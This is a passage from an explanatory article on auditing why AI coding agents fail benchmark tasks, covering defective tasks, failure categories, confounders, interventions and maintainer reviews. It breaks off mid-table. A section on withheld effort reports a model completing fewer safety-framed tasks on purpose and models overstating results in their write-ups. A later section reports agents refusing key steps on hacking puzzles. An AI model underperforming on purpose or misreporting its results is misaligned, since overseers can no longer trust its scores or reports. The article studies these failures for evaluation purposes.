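On Terminal-Bench, agents passed all but three of the 28 defective tasks at least once before the repairs. If agents pass a share q of the defective tasks, d(1 − q) replaces d in the formula wherever d stands alone. The average pass rate on those 28 tasks was 35%. If q is 35%, 10% of tasks are defective and agents solve 95% of the sound ones, the share of failures on defective tasks drops from 69% to 59%.

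The formula also assumes that the defect causes every failure on a defective task. But an agent that solves only half of the sound tasks would probably fail about half of the defective ones even if they were repaired. Multiplying the result by s leaves only the failures that a repair would turn into passes. With 10% of tasks defective, these make up 9% of the weaker agent's failures and 66% of the stronger agent's, which widens the gap between the two. Both figures would be lower if the defective tasks were harder than the rest, as they seem to have been on Terminal-Bench.

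The value of d can differ between agents and change over time. Buchanan and colleagues note that better models can find valid solutions that the tests were not written to accept, which would make more tasks defective for a strong agent than for a weak one. Refusals also differ between models, and d falls whenever maintainers repair the tasks.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in a rule of thumb that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. The evidence is mixed. After the repairs, agents began to solve all three Terminal-Bench tasks that had a pass rate of zero, though they solved one of them only 7% of the time. But Brand and Denain read tasks that five leading systems had all failed, and found defects in only 35% of them. Those were 2025 systems with far fewer attempts than Anthropic has in mind. Someone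 still has to read a task that no agent has solved to find out whether it is broken.

An auditor also can't assume that defects cause the same share of failures for every agent. In the invented audit, 30% of the runs fail and defects cause 20% of those failures, so defects spoil 6% of all runs. If nobody repairs the tasks and a new model passes 95% of the remaining runs, defects will cause 56% of its failures.

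## What audits have found about the agents' own errors

In 2024, SWE-agent's developers published an early breakdown of why a coding agent fails. They ran the scaffold with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and examined the 248 failures. They defined nine failure categories based on behavior they had seen, labeled 15 runs by hand, and had GPT-4o label the whole set. GPT-4o attributed 52.0% of the failures to wrong or overly narrow fixes and 23.4% to edit loops, in which the agent keeps making edits that don't work. All other causes, including failure to find the right code, made up less than a quarter. GPT-4o agreed with the developers on 87% of the hand-labeled runs, but because there were only 15, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

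Later studies covered many more runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) and *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' edits with the reference patches. For *Beyond Final Code* (2026), Chen, Ma and Jiang searched transcripts and test logs for error messages. For *RepoLaunch* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues read 100 failed runs and had a model sort the rest.

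| Study | Runs covered | What people read | What software sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majgaonkar and colleagues | Three agents on SWE-bench Lite and Verified | Runs on three tasks, drawn at random from tasks that only one agent solved | All runs, by comparing patches |
| Chen and colleagues | 3,977 runs by eight top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified | Test logs of 56 unexplained failures | All transcripts and test logs, by text search |
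| Kim and colleagues | 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds | 100 failures drawn at random from one group of 914 | All runs, by a fixed rule |
| Li and colleagues | Six models on new tasks in several languages | 100 failed runs, with no stated method of selection | All failed runs, by GPT-5.2 |

None of the main percentages come from people reading a random sample. They also include failures on defective tasks, so they can overstate the agents' own errors.

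### Finding the right code

Majgaonkar and colleagues checked whether each agent's final patch changed every file in the reference patch. Among failed runs, 72% to 81% did so on SWE-bench Lite, depending on the agent, and 59% to 67% did so on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Lite includes only single-file fixes, while Verified sometimes requires changes to several files. On both benchmarks, more than 90% of successful runs changed every file in the reference patch.

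Kim and colleagues divided the work into finding files, reading functions and editing functions. For each stage, they calculated how much of the reference patch the agent had covered. For editing, the formula is

recall = reference functions the agent edited / all functions in the reference patch

Each failed run was assigned to the first stage at which recall fell below one half. Runs that passed all three thresholds went into a fourth group, in which the agent edited the right functions but wrote a wrong fix. The table shows results for four of the seven models in the SWE-agent scaffold. PolyBench Verified is a benchmark of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

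| Model and benchmark | Didn't find the files | Didn't read the functions | Edited the wrong functions | Edited the right functions badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
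| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, PolyBench Verified | 61.4% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PolyBench Verified | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failures, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. In a third scaffold, which offers only a command line, three of these models did so in 58% to 68% of their failures. The other two more often failed because they didn't find the right files or read the right functions.

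A run counts as having edited "the right functions" even if the agent edits only one of two functions changed in the reference patch. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share in SWE-agent fell to between 53% and 59%, which was still the largest group for all five models. The count also seems to include functions that the agent edited at any point in the run. The paper defines this stage by the functions changed in the final patch, but in two of its three worked examples the final patch changes none of the right ones.

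The two patch comparisons differ on how closely successful agents follow the reference patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 28% to 32% of successful changes on SWE-bench Verified touched all the reference functions. Kim and colleagues found that more than 90% of successful runs covered at least four fifths of them. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two teams' programs probably identified functions differently. The finding about files is more reliable than any exact percentage for functions.

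Defective tasks make the last column harder to interpret, because a correct fix that unfair tests reject goes into the same group as a bad edit. GPT-5, running in SWE-agent, failed 170 of the 500 tasks. If its failures included all 82 tasks that OpenAI found defective, those 82 would account for nearly half of them.

The shift from search errors to bad edits is clearest between weak and strong models on SWE-bench. It is less clear over time, because wrong fixes already made up about half of the failures in 2024. The shift also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench, with the same two scaffolds, the five stronger models edited the right functions in only 21% to 34% of their failures. Finding the right code was also a major problem on Li and colleagues' newer tasks, even though their models included GPT-5.5. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 Python projects, most of them well known, so models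 may have learned from their training data where the relevant code is.

### Understanding the fault

An agent can open the right file and still misunderstand why the code fails. For each of three agents, Majgaonkar and colleagues randomly drew one task that only that agent had solved, and read the runs closely. In four of the six failed runs, the agent misunderstood the problem.

Two of those runs concerned a bug in sympy, a mathematics library that gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. The agents in OpenHands and Prometheus, a scaffold that maps the codebase before making changes, both attributed the bug to how one function handled symbols. Their fixes caused new errors, which they tried to fix with more code. The OpenHands agent's change failed the project's test for division but produced the expected output in the agent's own tests, apparently because those tests missed the same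 problem as the fix.

SWE-agent, with Claude 4 Sonnet, traced the error to integer division where the calculation needed fractions. It added a check that compared the simplified result with the original and kept the original number type if they differed. The reference patch instead fixes the problem in a function that converts fractions to polynomials, but both approaches work.

In the other two failed runs, the agents explained the fault correctly, unlike the sympy agents, but needed help turning the explanation into code. Pylint was checking files that the user had told it to ignore, because it applied the ignore list too late. SWE-agent's first change made pylint ignore every file, and the agent never gave the relevant function access to the user's settings. Prometheus planned a sensible fix but hit a limit while still trying to find out how the settings worked.

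Three tasks are too few to show how common each problem is, and tasks that only one of three agents can solve may be unusual. Kim and colleagues found similar confusion when they read ten PolyBench runs in which the agent had viewed the right file but never tried to edit it. In six, it decided that the fix belonged in a neighboring module. In one of these, the bug was in Django's general database code, but the agent edited code specific to the PostgreSQL database. In the other four, the agent viewed the right file several times, wrote scripts to reproduce the bug, and submitted an empty or unrelated change.

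### Making a correct edit and keeping it

Edit loops seem to have become much less common. Li and colleagues developed 11 failure categories from 100 failed runs and earlier studies, then had GPT-5.2 apply them to all the failures. Edit loops accounted for less than 4%, compared with 23.4% in 2024.

The two figures come from different tasks, programming languages and labeling models. Li and colleagues say only that GPT-5.2's labels differed from the manual ones by no more than 20%, which leaves room for large errors in a small category. But a decline is plausible. In 2024, SWE-agent's editing tool required line numbers and exact indentation. The newer version replaces one piece of text with another, and Kim and colleagues found that 97% to 99.5% of the stronger models' replacement commands on SWE-bench Verified worked, though a command that works can still make the wrong edit.

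Kim and colleagues sorted all 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had reached the right functions, to find out what went wrong afterward. Their rule is based on how many of the reference patch's deleted lines appear in the agent's edits, how much of the patch's added code appears there, and how many times the agent edited the right file.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
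|---|---|---|
| At least three edits to the right file, with little resemblance to the reference patch | 266 | 29.1% |
| An edit close to the reference patch, later overwritten or spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Right file, wrong function | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

The paper groups the first two rows under the name "coherence collapse", meaning that the agent reaches the right code but then loses or abandons its progress. They make up 39.7% of the 914 failures, or 22.6% of all failures sorted for this scaffold and benchmark.

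In one run, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from checking the maximum length of a text field when no maximum was set. At step 34, it made exactly the same change as the reference patch. At step 48, it tried to make the fix again, replaced a larger block of code and deleted an unrelated setting. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

In another case, GPT-5 had to fix how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It edited the right file twice, but both versions were wrong. Two more edits failed because the text it tried to replace had already changed. It then stopped editing that file and submitted an unrelated change to database migration code.

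The evidence that these agents had a good solution and lost it, as the name "coherence collapse" suggests, is strong in only a few cases. When Kim and colleagues compared the 97 spoiled edits with the reference patches more closely, five matched exactly and 25 nearly matched. Another 66 matched only partly, and one was different. In a matplotlib run from this group, GPT-5 first made one of the two changes in the reference patch, then made the other with an extra mistake, so it never had a complete fix.

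The larger group, 266 runs, is also less certain. According to the paper's description, none of the agent's edits survive into the final change. However, the published rule requires only three edits and little overlap with the reference patch, so an agent that steadily builds a wrong fix in three steps would also qualify. The rate of these failures rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, though the length of a run may be either a cause or a result of the failure. The rate of spoiled near-correct edits stayed at around 10% to 11% regardless of run length.

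A second author tested the rule by labeling 100 of the 914 failures, drawn at random, without seeing the rule's labels. Agreement was 0.80 for three broad categories and 0.68 for the full set of six. In all ten disagreements over the broad categories, the author's label was coherence collapse and the rule's was not, so the rule may undercount it. But the test compared the rule with only one person, who used definitions written for the rule, so it doesn't show that two outsiders would independently recognize coherence collapse.

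For the strongest models, writing the wrong logic in the right place seems to be at least as important as coherence collapse, in which the agent loses track of a good edit. For GPT-5, the rates were 34.2% for wrong logic and 33.3% for coherence collapse. On PolyBench, they were 33.9% and 32.3% across all seven models, although the paper calls coherence collapse the largest theme on both benchmarks. Both differences are too small to establish a ranking.

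### Two tests of the diagnosis

If agents undo their own correct fixes, keeping those fixes should raise the pass rate. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the five intermediate edits that exactly matched the reference patch, and all five passed.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the reference patch passes the same tests. It confirms that the agents had working fixes before they submitted broken ones. But the researchers did not rerun any agents with a system for saving good edits. Such a system would have to recognize a good edit without the hidden tests, and running even the visible tests after every edit could take a lot of compute. Even if it turned all 30 exact and near matches into passes, the average pass rate across the 3,500 runs would rise by less than one percentage point.

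In the second test, Kim and colleagues tried to keep an agent from abandoning the right code. They reran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Whenever it opened a file that at least three of the other six models had also opened on that task, it received a message confirming that the file was relevant.

The pass rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. If the messages had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the evidence for an improvement is weak. When the messages instead relied on the reference patch, which would not be available in real work, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points, and chance was a much less likely explanation.

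About half of the files the models agreed on were not in the reference patch, which may explain some of the new failures. Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about coherence collapse, because a message about which file matters could just help the agent search. A better test would give one group of agents that message, warn another group before they overwrite an earlier edit, and compare both with new unassisted runs.

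### Checking the work

Agents often submit changes they have not checked properly. Chen and colleagues studied eight agents that ranked near the top of SWE-bench Verified in January 2025. Of the agents' 1,832 failures, 1,521 (83%) had test logs containing a crash or a syntax error. Only 10% had logs showing that the code ran but gave the wrong result. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents misjudge their changes and stop too early.

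The 83% probably overstates how often agents submitted code that couldn't run. As in OpenAI's pylint example, a hidden test can cause an import error even when the change works. A log can also contain errors from other parts of the project.

Agents rarely seem to have seen the error and submitted anyway. The researchers found only 51 cases in which an error that came up during the agent's own work reappeared in the final tests. So in most failures, the agent either hadn't run the relevant code or had run it under conditions that didn't reveal the problem. A rule against submitting with an unresolved error would catch few of these runs. To catch more, the agent would need to run more of the project's existing tests, and it would still miss some of the hidden requirements.

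Li and colleagues found that agents most often failed to reproduce a bug or check a fix because they didn't know how to run the project. The environments were already set up, but the agents still had to work out the right commands. On Windows, these problems were more common and errors in the fix itself were less common. Many of the Windows tasks only required adapting code that already worked on Linux, such as by changing the format of file paths.

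Li and colleagues' main project was an agent that sets up software projects so that other agents can work on them. They read 100 cases where it failed to build a project and 100 where it failed to produce commands for rebuilding and testing one, then had GPT-5.2 label the remaining failures. The main problems were commands that ran out of time or memory and tests that the agent couldn't get to run. Each command had a 30-minute limit, and the researchers think more time and computing power would solve most of the time and memory failures.

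The setup agent's output includes working test commands for each project. Giving these to the agent that fixes bugs would be an easy experiment. If that agent's pass rate rose sharply, many apparent failures to check the work would turn out to be failures to find the right command. Such tests are meant to catch changes that break working code, which accounted for 5.9% of failures on the Linux tasks.

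### Following instructions

These studies provide little evidence about agents that ignore instructions, mainly because they have no category for it. If an issue asks for two changes and the agent makes only one, the run would probably count as an incorrect implementation under the 2024 categories. Under Li and colleagues' categories, it would count as an incorrect solution. The closest category in Kim and colleagues' study is an incomplete fix or missing edge case, which accounted for 11% to 13% of the sorted failures for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, a higher share than for any other model.

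Zhao and colleagues had a category for not following instructions, which covered 14.9% of their Terminal-Bench failures. That doesn't mean agents follow instructions less well on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, because a bug report often describes a symptom and leaves the solution open, while a command-line task may list exact file names and formats. To compare the two, a reader would have to list every explicit requirement before reading the transcript, then check which ones the agent met.

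### Withheld effort and misleading reports

Agents can also fail at tasks they can do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. The comparison shows that the model could have completed more of the safety-framed items, though someone who saw only the lower score could easily conclude that the tasks were too hard.

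Categories based on the final code don't capture this kind of failure well, because an agent that holds back may submit the same unfinished change as one that is stuck. A reader can look for a working approach that the agent dropped without a reason, but running the same task under a different description provides stronger evidence.

An agent's report can also hide a failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, respectively, but their write-ups overstated the results. Auditors of such work should calculate the result from the experiment logs before reading the agent's summary.

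## Comparing failed runs with successful ones

In 28 of the 40 failures in the invented audit, the agent never ran the project's tests. This points to a cause only if the agent skips the tests less often when it succeeds. If it also skips them in 70% of its successes, runs without the tests fail no more often than runs with them, and skipping them doesn't explain the failures. The auditor therefore needs to read some successes to learn the habit's base rate, meaning how common it is among all runs.

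### Reading 40 successes

The auditor draws 40 of the 560 successes at random and counts how often the agent in each sample submits without running any test, its own or the project's, after its last edit. The agent does this in 20 of the 40 failures and 16 of the 40 successes.

In the pooled sample of 80 transcripts, 56% of the runs without a final test failed (20 of 36), compared with 45% of the runs with one (20 of 44). These rates can't both be right, because the agent fails only 30% of its runs overall. They are too high because the auditor read as many failures as successes, although successes are more than twice as common. Each failure in the sample represents 240/40 = 6 runs, and each success represents 560/40 = 14.

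| | Failures read | Successes read | Failure risk, unweighted | Estimated failures | Estimated successes | Failure risk, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final test | 20 | 16 | 56% | 120 | 224 | 35% |
| Final test | 20 | 24 | 45% | 120 | 336 | 26% |

The risk ratio is the failure risk with the habit divided by the risk without it. After weighting, it is 34.9%/26.3%, or about 1.3. The unweighted table overstates both risks but gives a lower ratio of 1.2. The odds ratio, (20 × 24)/(20 × 16) = 1.5, is the same with or without weighting because the weights cancel, but reading it as "fails 50% more often" overstates the difference.

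With only 40 transcripts from each group, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.4, so skipping the final test might be associated with more than twice the risk of failure or with a lower risk. If the shares stayed the same, the auditor would have to read about 190 transcripts from each group before the interval excluded 1.

The ratio also limits how many failures the habit could explain. Even if skipping the final test causes the whole difference, always running one would lower the failure rate in those 344 runs from 35% to 26%. That would prevent about 30 of the 240 failures, or an eighth, although the habit appears in half of them.

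### Long runs and hard tasks

Even an exact risk ratio can mislead, because the task may affect both the habit and the outcome. The best-studied case is run length. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and suggested saving computing power by stopping runs early when they seem likely to fail.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção examined this pattern in 9,374 transcripts from 19 agents built from eight scaffolds and 14 models. Apart from a few missing runs, every agent attempted the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they could compare failures with successes in two ways.

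| What stays the same | Runs compared | Result | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its failures and its successes on all tasks | Failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% | Agents fail more often on hard tasks |
| The task | Agents that failed it and agents that solved it | Failures were shorter, at 39.6 steps on average against 44.0 | Stronger agents supply more of the successes |

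Differences in task difficulty alone can produce the first result. For example, an agent might always take 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, whether it succeeds or not. If it attempts 100 of each and solves 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones, its 120 successes average (90 × 20 + 30 × 60)/120 = 30 steps, and its 80 failures average (10 × 20 + 70 × 60)/80 = 55. The failures are 83% longer, even though length is unrelated to the outcome on any given task. In the real data, all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

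The second comparison removes this effect by covering only the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The successful runs were longer on 263 of them. A step limit could therefore end many runs that were about to succeed.

Even if successful runs take more steps than failed ones, the extra steps may not be why they succeed. The agents that solve a task tend to be stronger than those that fail it, and stronger agents may take more steps for other reasons. Changing the model inside the SWE-agent scaffold moved the pass rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points, so the successful and failed runs can come from very different agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção say that run length reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's ability, and they advise against using it alone to detect failure.

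Task difficulty could also explain the whole risk ratio of 1.3 in the invented audit. Suppose the 800 runs are split evenly between easy tasks, where the agent fails 10% of the time, and hard tasks, where it fails 50% of the time. The agent skips the final test more often on hard tasks, perhaps because it has used up most of its budget.

| | Runs without a final test | Failures | Runs with a final test | Failures |
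|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 130 | 13 (10%) | 270 | 27 (10%) |
| Hard tasks | 214 | 107 (50%) | 186 | 93 (50%) |
| All tasks | 344 | 120 (35%) | 456 | 120 (26%) |

The bottom row matches the audit's estimates, but skipping the test makes no difference on either kind of task. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the habit and the outcome and so creates a link between them.

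Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, reached a similar conclusion about bad habits in 2,500 runs from the scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. They wrote fixed rules to detect patterns such as repeated searches and skipped checks. The patterns were mainly signs of a difficult task, with search loops the most consistent sign, and the researchers do not treat them as causes of individual failures. Failed and successful runs on the same task differed little in which files the agents chose, and more in which functions they chose and how they finished the work.

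### Comparing attempts by the same agent

An auditor can hold both the agent and the task constant by comparing repeated attempts. Mehtiyev and Assunção could not do this because they had only one run per agent and task. Mixed results are common enough to make the comparison practical. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a study of agents working on scientific code, 28.0% of model-task pairs had at least one success and one failure in the first three attempts.

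The invented agent attempts each task four times, so the auditor could choose 40 tasks with mixed results and read one failed run and one successful run from each. Suppose both runs skip the final test on 10 tasks, only the failed run skips it on another 10, and only the successful run skips it on 6. The test is still skipped in 20 failed runs and 16 successful ones, but only the 16 tasks where the two runs differ provide evidence about whether skipping it is linked to failure. If there were no link, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time.

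This design leaves out every task that the agent always fails, and the developer may most want to understand those tasks. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, none of the 19 agents solved 55 of the tasks, and 12 of those needed changes to at most ten lines in one file. Because these 12 tasks had no successful runs to read, the researchers compared them with 25 tasks that every agent solved and that needed similarly small fixes.

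The size of the fix did not distinguish solved tasks from unsolved ones. Five of the 90 features tested did distinguish them at the usual 5% threshold, but chance alone would produce four or five such results. The clearest difference was that unsolved tasks had more tests for the agent to turn from failing to passing, an average of 2.4 compared with 1.2 for solved tasks.

The researchers then read the best agents' attempts at the 12 unsolved tasks. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. The researchers attribute ten of the failures to poor judgment about where in the program's structure to make the change, such as fixing the function that calls the faulty code instead of the faulty code itself. That may be right, but some of the 12 tasks may also be defective, since the more tests a task has, the more likely it is that one requires something the instruction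 doesn't mention.

### Habits of stronger and weaker agents

Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked for habits that distinguish successful agents. They measured three and correlated each with the agents' pass rates.

| Habit | Correlation with pass rate |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

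Two runs on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library, each took 32 steps. Kimi K2, in a scaffold called CodeSweep, read the code first, tried several fixes that failed and eventually got a test to pass. GPT-4, in SWE-agent, edited the code at the first step and then alternated between edits and errors until the end.

These correlations compare 19 different agents, not successful and failed runs by the same agent. Claude 3 Opus starts editing immediately and solves 15% of the tasks, while agents with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 take about nine steps before editing and solve 78% or 79%. The newer model may succeed because it reads first, or it may be better at programming and also happen to read first. The correlation between checking and success is also uncertain, because with 19 agents the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. One exception is an agent from Trae, which solved 78.5%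 of the tasks with almost no checks, while an agent from Sonar spent 39% of its steps on checks and solved 79.2%.

The researchers also found that an agent's habits hardly change with the size of the fix. They see this as a weakness, because the agents don't adapt to the task. The habits are also unlikely to explain why an agent fails one task and solves another, because an agent that reads for nine steps before every edit does so whether it fails or succeeds.

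Agents with very different habits can also do equally well. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 runs and found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had pass rates within one percentage point of each other. It compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs, and 58 pairs differed clearly on at least three. Fewer than 1% of comparisons between two halves of the same agent's runs showed that many differences. So a habit that distinguishes a strong agent from a weak one may just be part of that model's style.

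### Changing the habit

Experimenters can test whether a habit matters by changing it. They decide which runs get the new instruction, so a task's difficulty can't affect both which runs get it and how those runs turn out. Kim and colleagues tested their diagnosis this way by telling GPT-5 which files were relevant.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' habit of writing new test files, first by comparing runs and then through an intervention. The comparison covered six models on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner wrote new test files in 277 of its 300 successes and 165 of its 200 failures. It therefore failed 37% of the time when it wrote tests and 60% of the time when it didn't, a risk ratio of 1.6. An auditor with these figures might well tell the agent to write tests every time.

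The researchers then ran DeepSeek on the same 500 tasks and told it not to write new test files. It stopped writing them on 373 tasks. If the missing tests had caused the higher risk, leaving them out should have led to about 86 more failures. DeepSeek solved only nine fewer tasks, 291 instead of 300, with a 95% interval from 29 fewer to 11 more. Most of the original difference must have had another cause. For example, a run that breaks down early may produce neither a test file nor a fix.

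The results for the other models were similar.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the habit changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 466 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 184 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 340 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 373 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

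None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that new tests are useless. For Kimi, the interval includes a loss of 6.4 percentage points, which many developers would not accept in return for cheaper runs. The agents could still use the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would do without any testing. The original runs were public, and some used a slightly different version of the scaffold, so Chen, Peng and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the instruction alone.

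GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Someone who read only the 27 new successes could easily credit the new tests for them. A second set of runs with the original prompt would show how many results change without any intervention.

In the invented audit, the obvious experiment is to require the agent to run a test after its last edit. Even if skipping that test causes the whole difference in failure risk, the rule would lower the failure rate only from 30% to about 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, the team would need roughly 2,300 runs with the rule and 2,300 without it, or somewhat fewer if both groups used the same tasks. Nobody would have to read these runs, but they could be expensive.

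### Successes that hide faults

So far, a success has meant a run that passes the hidden tests. METR has twice examined whether such runs produce code that a project could use.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks took the original developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task several times in a basic scaffold, and 38% of its runs passed the developers' tests, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers picked one run per task at random, had time to review the code from 15 of these runs, and checked each for five kinds of fault.

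| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 changes was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five faults. METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the runs that passed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its code passed all 26 tests but repeated work done by an existing function in the project and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

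The four successes show that having too few tests had little to do with passing. An auditor who read only the 11 failures would have found this fault in 10 of them and might have listed it as a leading cause. A maintainer would still have wanted the missing tests, so a fault can matter in practice even if it is irrelevant to the benchmark score.

With 15 runs, the true share of mergeable changes could be as high as 18%. The evidence is much weaker for runs that pass the tests, because even if half of them were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. METR's own researchers judged the code and roughly estimated the repair times. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR notes that agents may do better elsewhere.

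The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used actual maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that AI agents wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know which PRs came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

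METR used this 68% as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted by maintainers would get an adjusted score of 34/68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem.

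If maintainers rejected half of the 560 successful runs in the hypothetical audit, the passes would include 280 faulty changes, more than the 240 failed runs. An audit of only the failures would miss over half of the work that maintainers would reject.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, and they worked without the automatic checks they normally use. On the other hand, METR told them not to penalize missing tests, which favored the agents.

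METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the faults.

The study's most disputed result is its trend over time. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark's pass rate, but called the evidence weak. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that acceptance had not risen at all since early 2025. The post tests three trend lines by leaving out one model at a time and predicting that model's result. A flat line had the smallest error, 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a steady rise.

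Five models are too few to settle this. One commenter on the post pointed out that the selection mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and ends before Claude Opus 4.5. The commenter wrote that most people saw a noticeable jump in quality around that model. Another objected that "mergeable" is vague, since the owner of a one-person project may accept code that a large project would reject.

Maintainers sometimes merge changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow code. When their speed was measured, 9 of 30 fixes brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that a fix worked.

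A run can also produce good code by a poor route. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they combined successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored every run out of 100, mainly on how much of a known route it covered and how steadily it moved from reading to editing to checking. Successes that scored below 47, which they called "Lucky Passes", made up 10.7% of all successes, ranging from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

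A low score doesn't establish that a "Lucky Pass" was due to luck. Sahoo and colleagues took the cutoff from a pilot study, where it was the value of a related score that best separated successes from failures. A Lucky Pass is therefore a success that looks like a failure, and an agent with a sound but unusual approach could also score low. If luck played a large part, the same agent should pass the same task less often when it tries again. The auditor in the invented example could check this with the other three attempts at each task.

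## Using language models to read transcripts at scale

The readers in the invented audit have covered 40 failures and 40 successes, leaving 720 of the 800 runs unread. A scanner, or automated reader, can label the rest. It can be a simple text search or a language model with a written rubric. Both kinds make mistakes, which the auditor has to measure before trusting the counts.

### Building a scanner for refusals

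When Dubois and colleagues read low-scoring runs on a set of hacking puzzles, they found agents refusing to take key steps. To see how common this was, they first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but models from different generations refuse in different words, and it missed some clear refusals that contained none of these phrases. A search like this can also flag messages that aren't refusals, such as when an agent writes "sorry, wrong directory" and carries on.

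The researchers then wrote a rubric for a language model, with four categories:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
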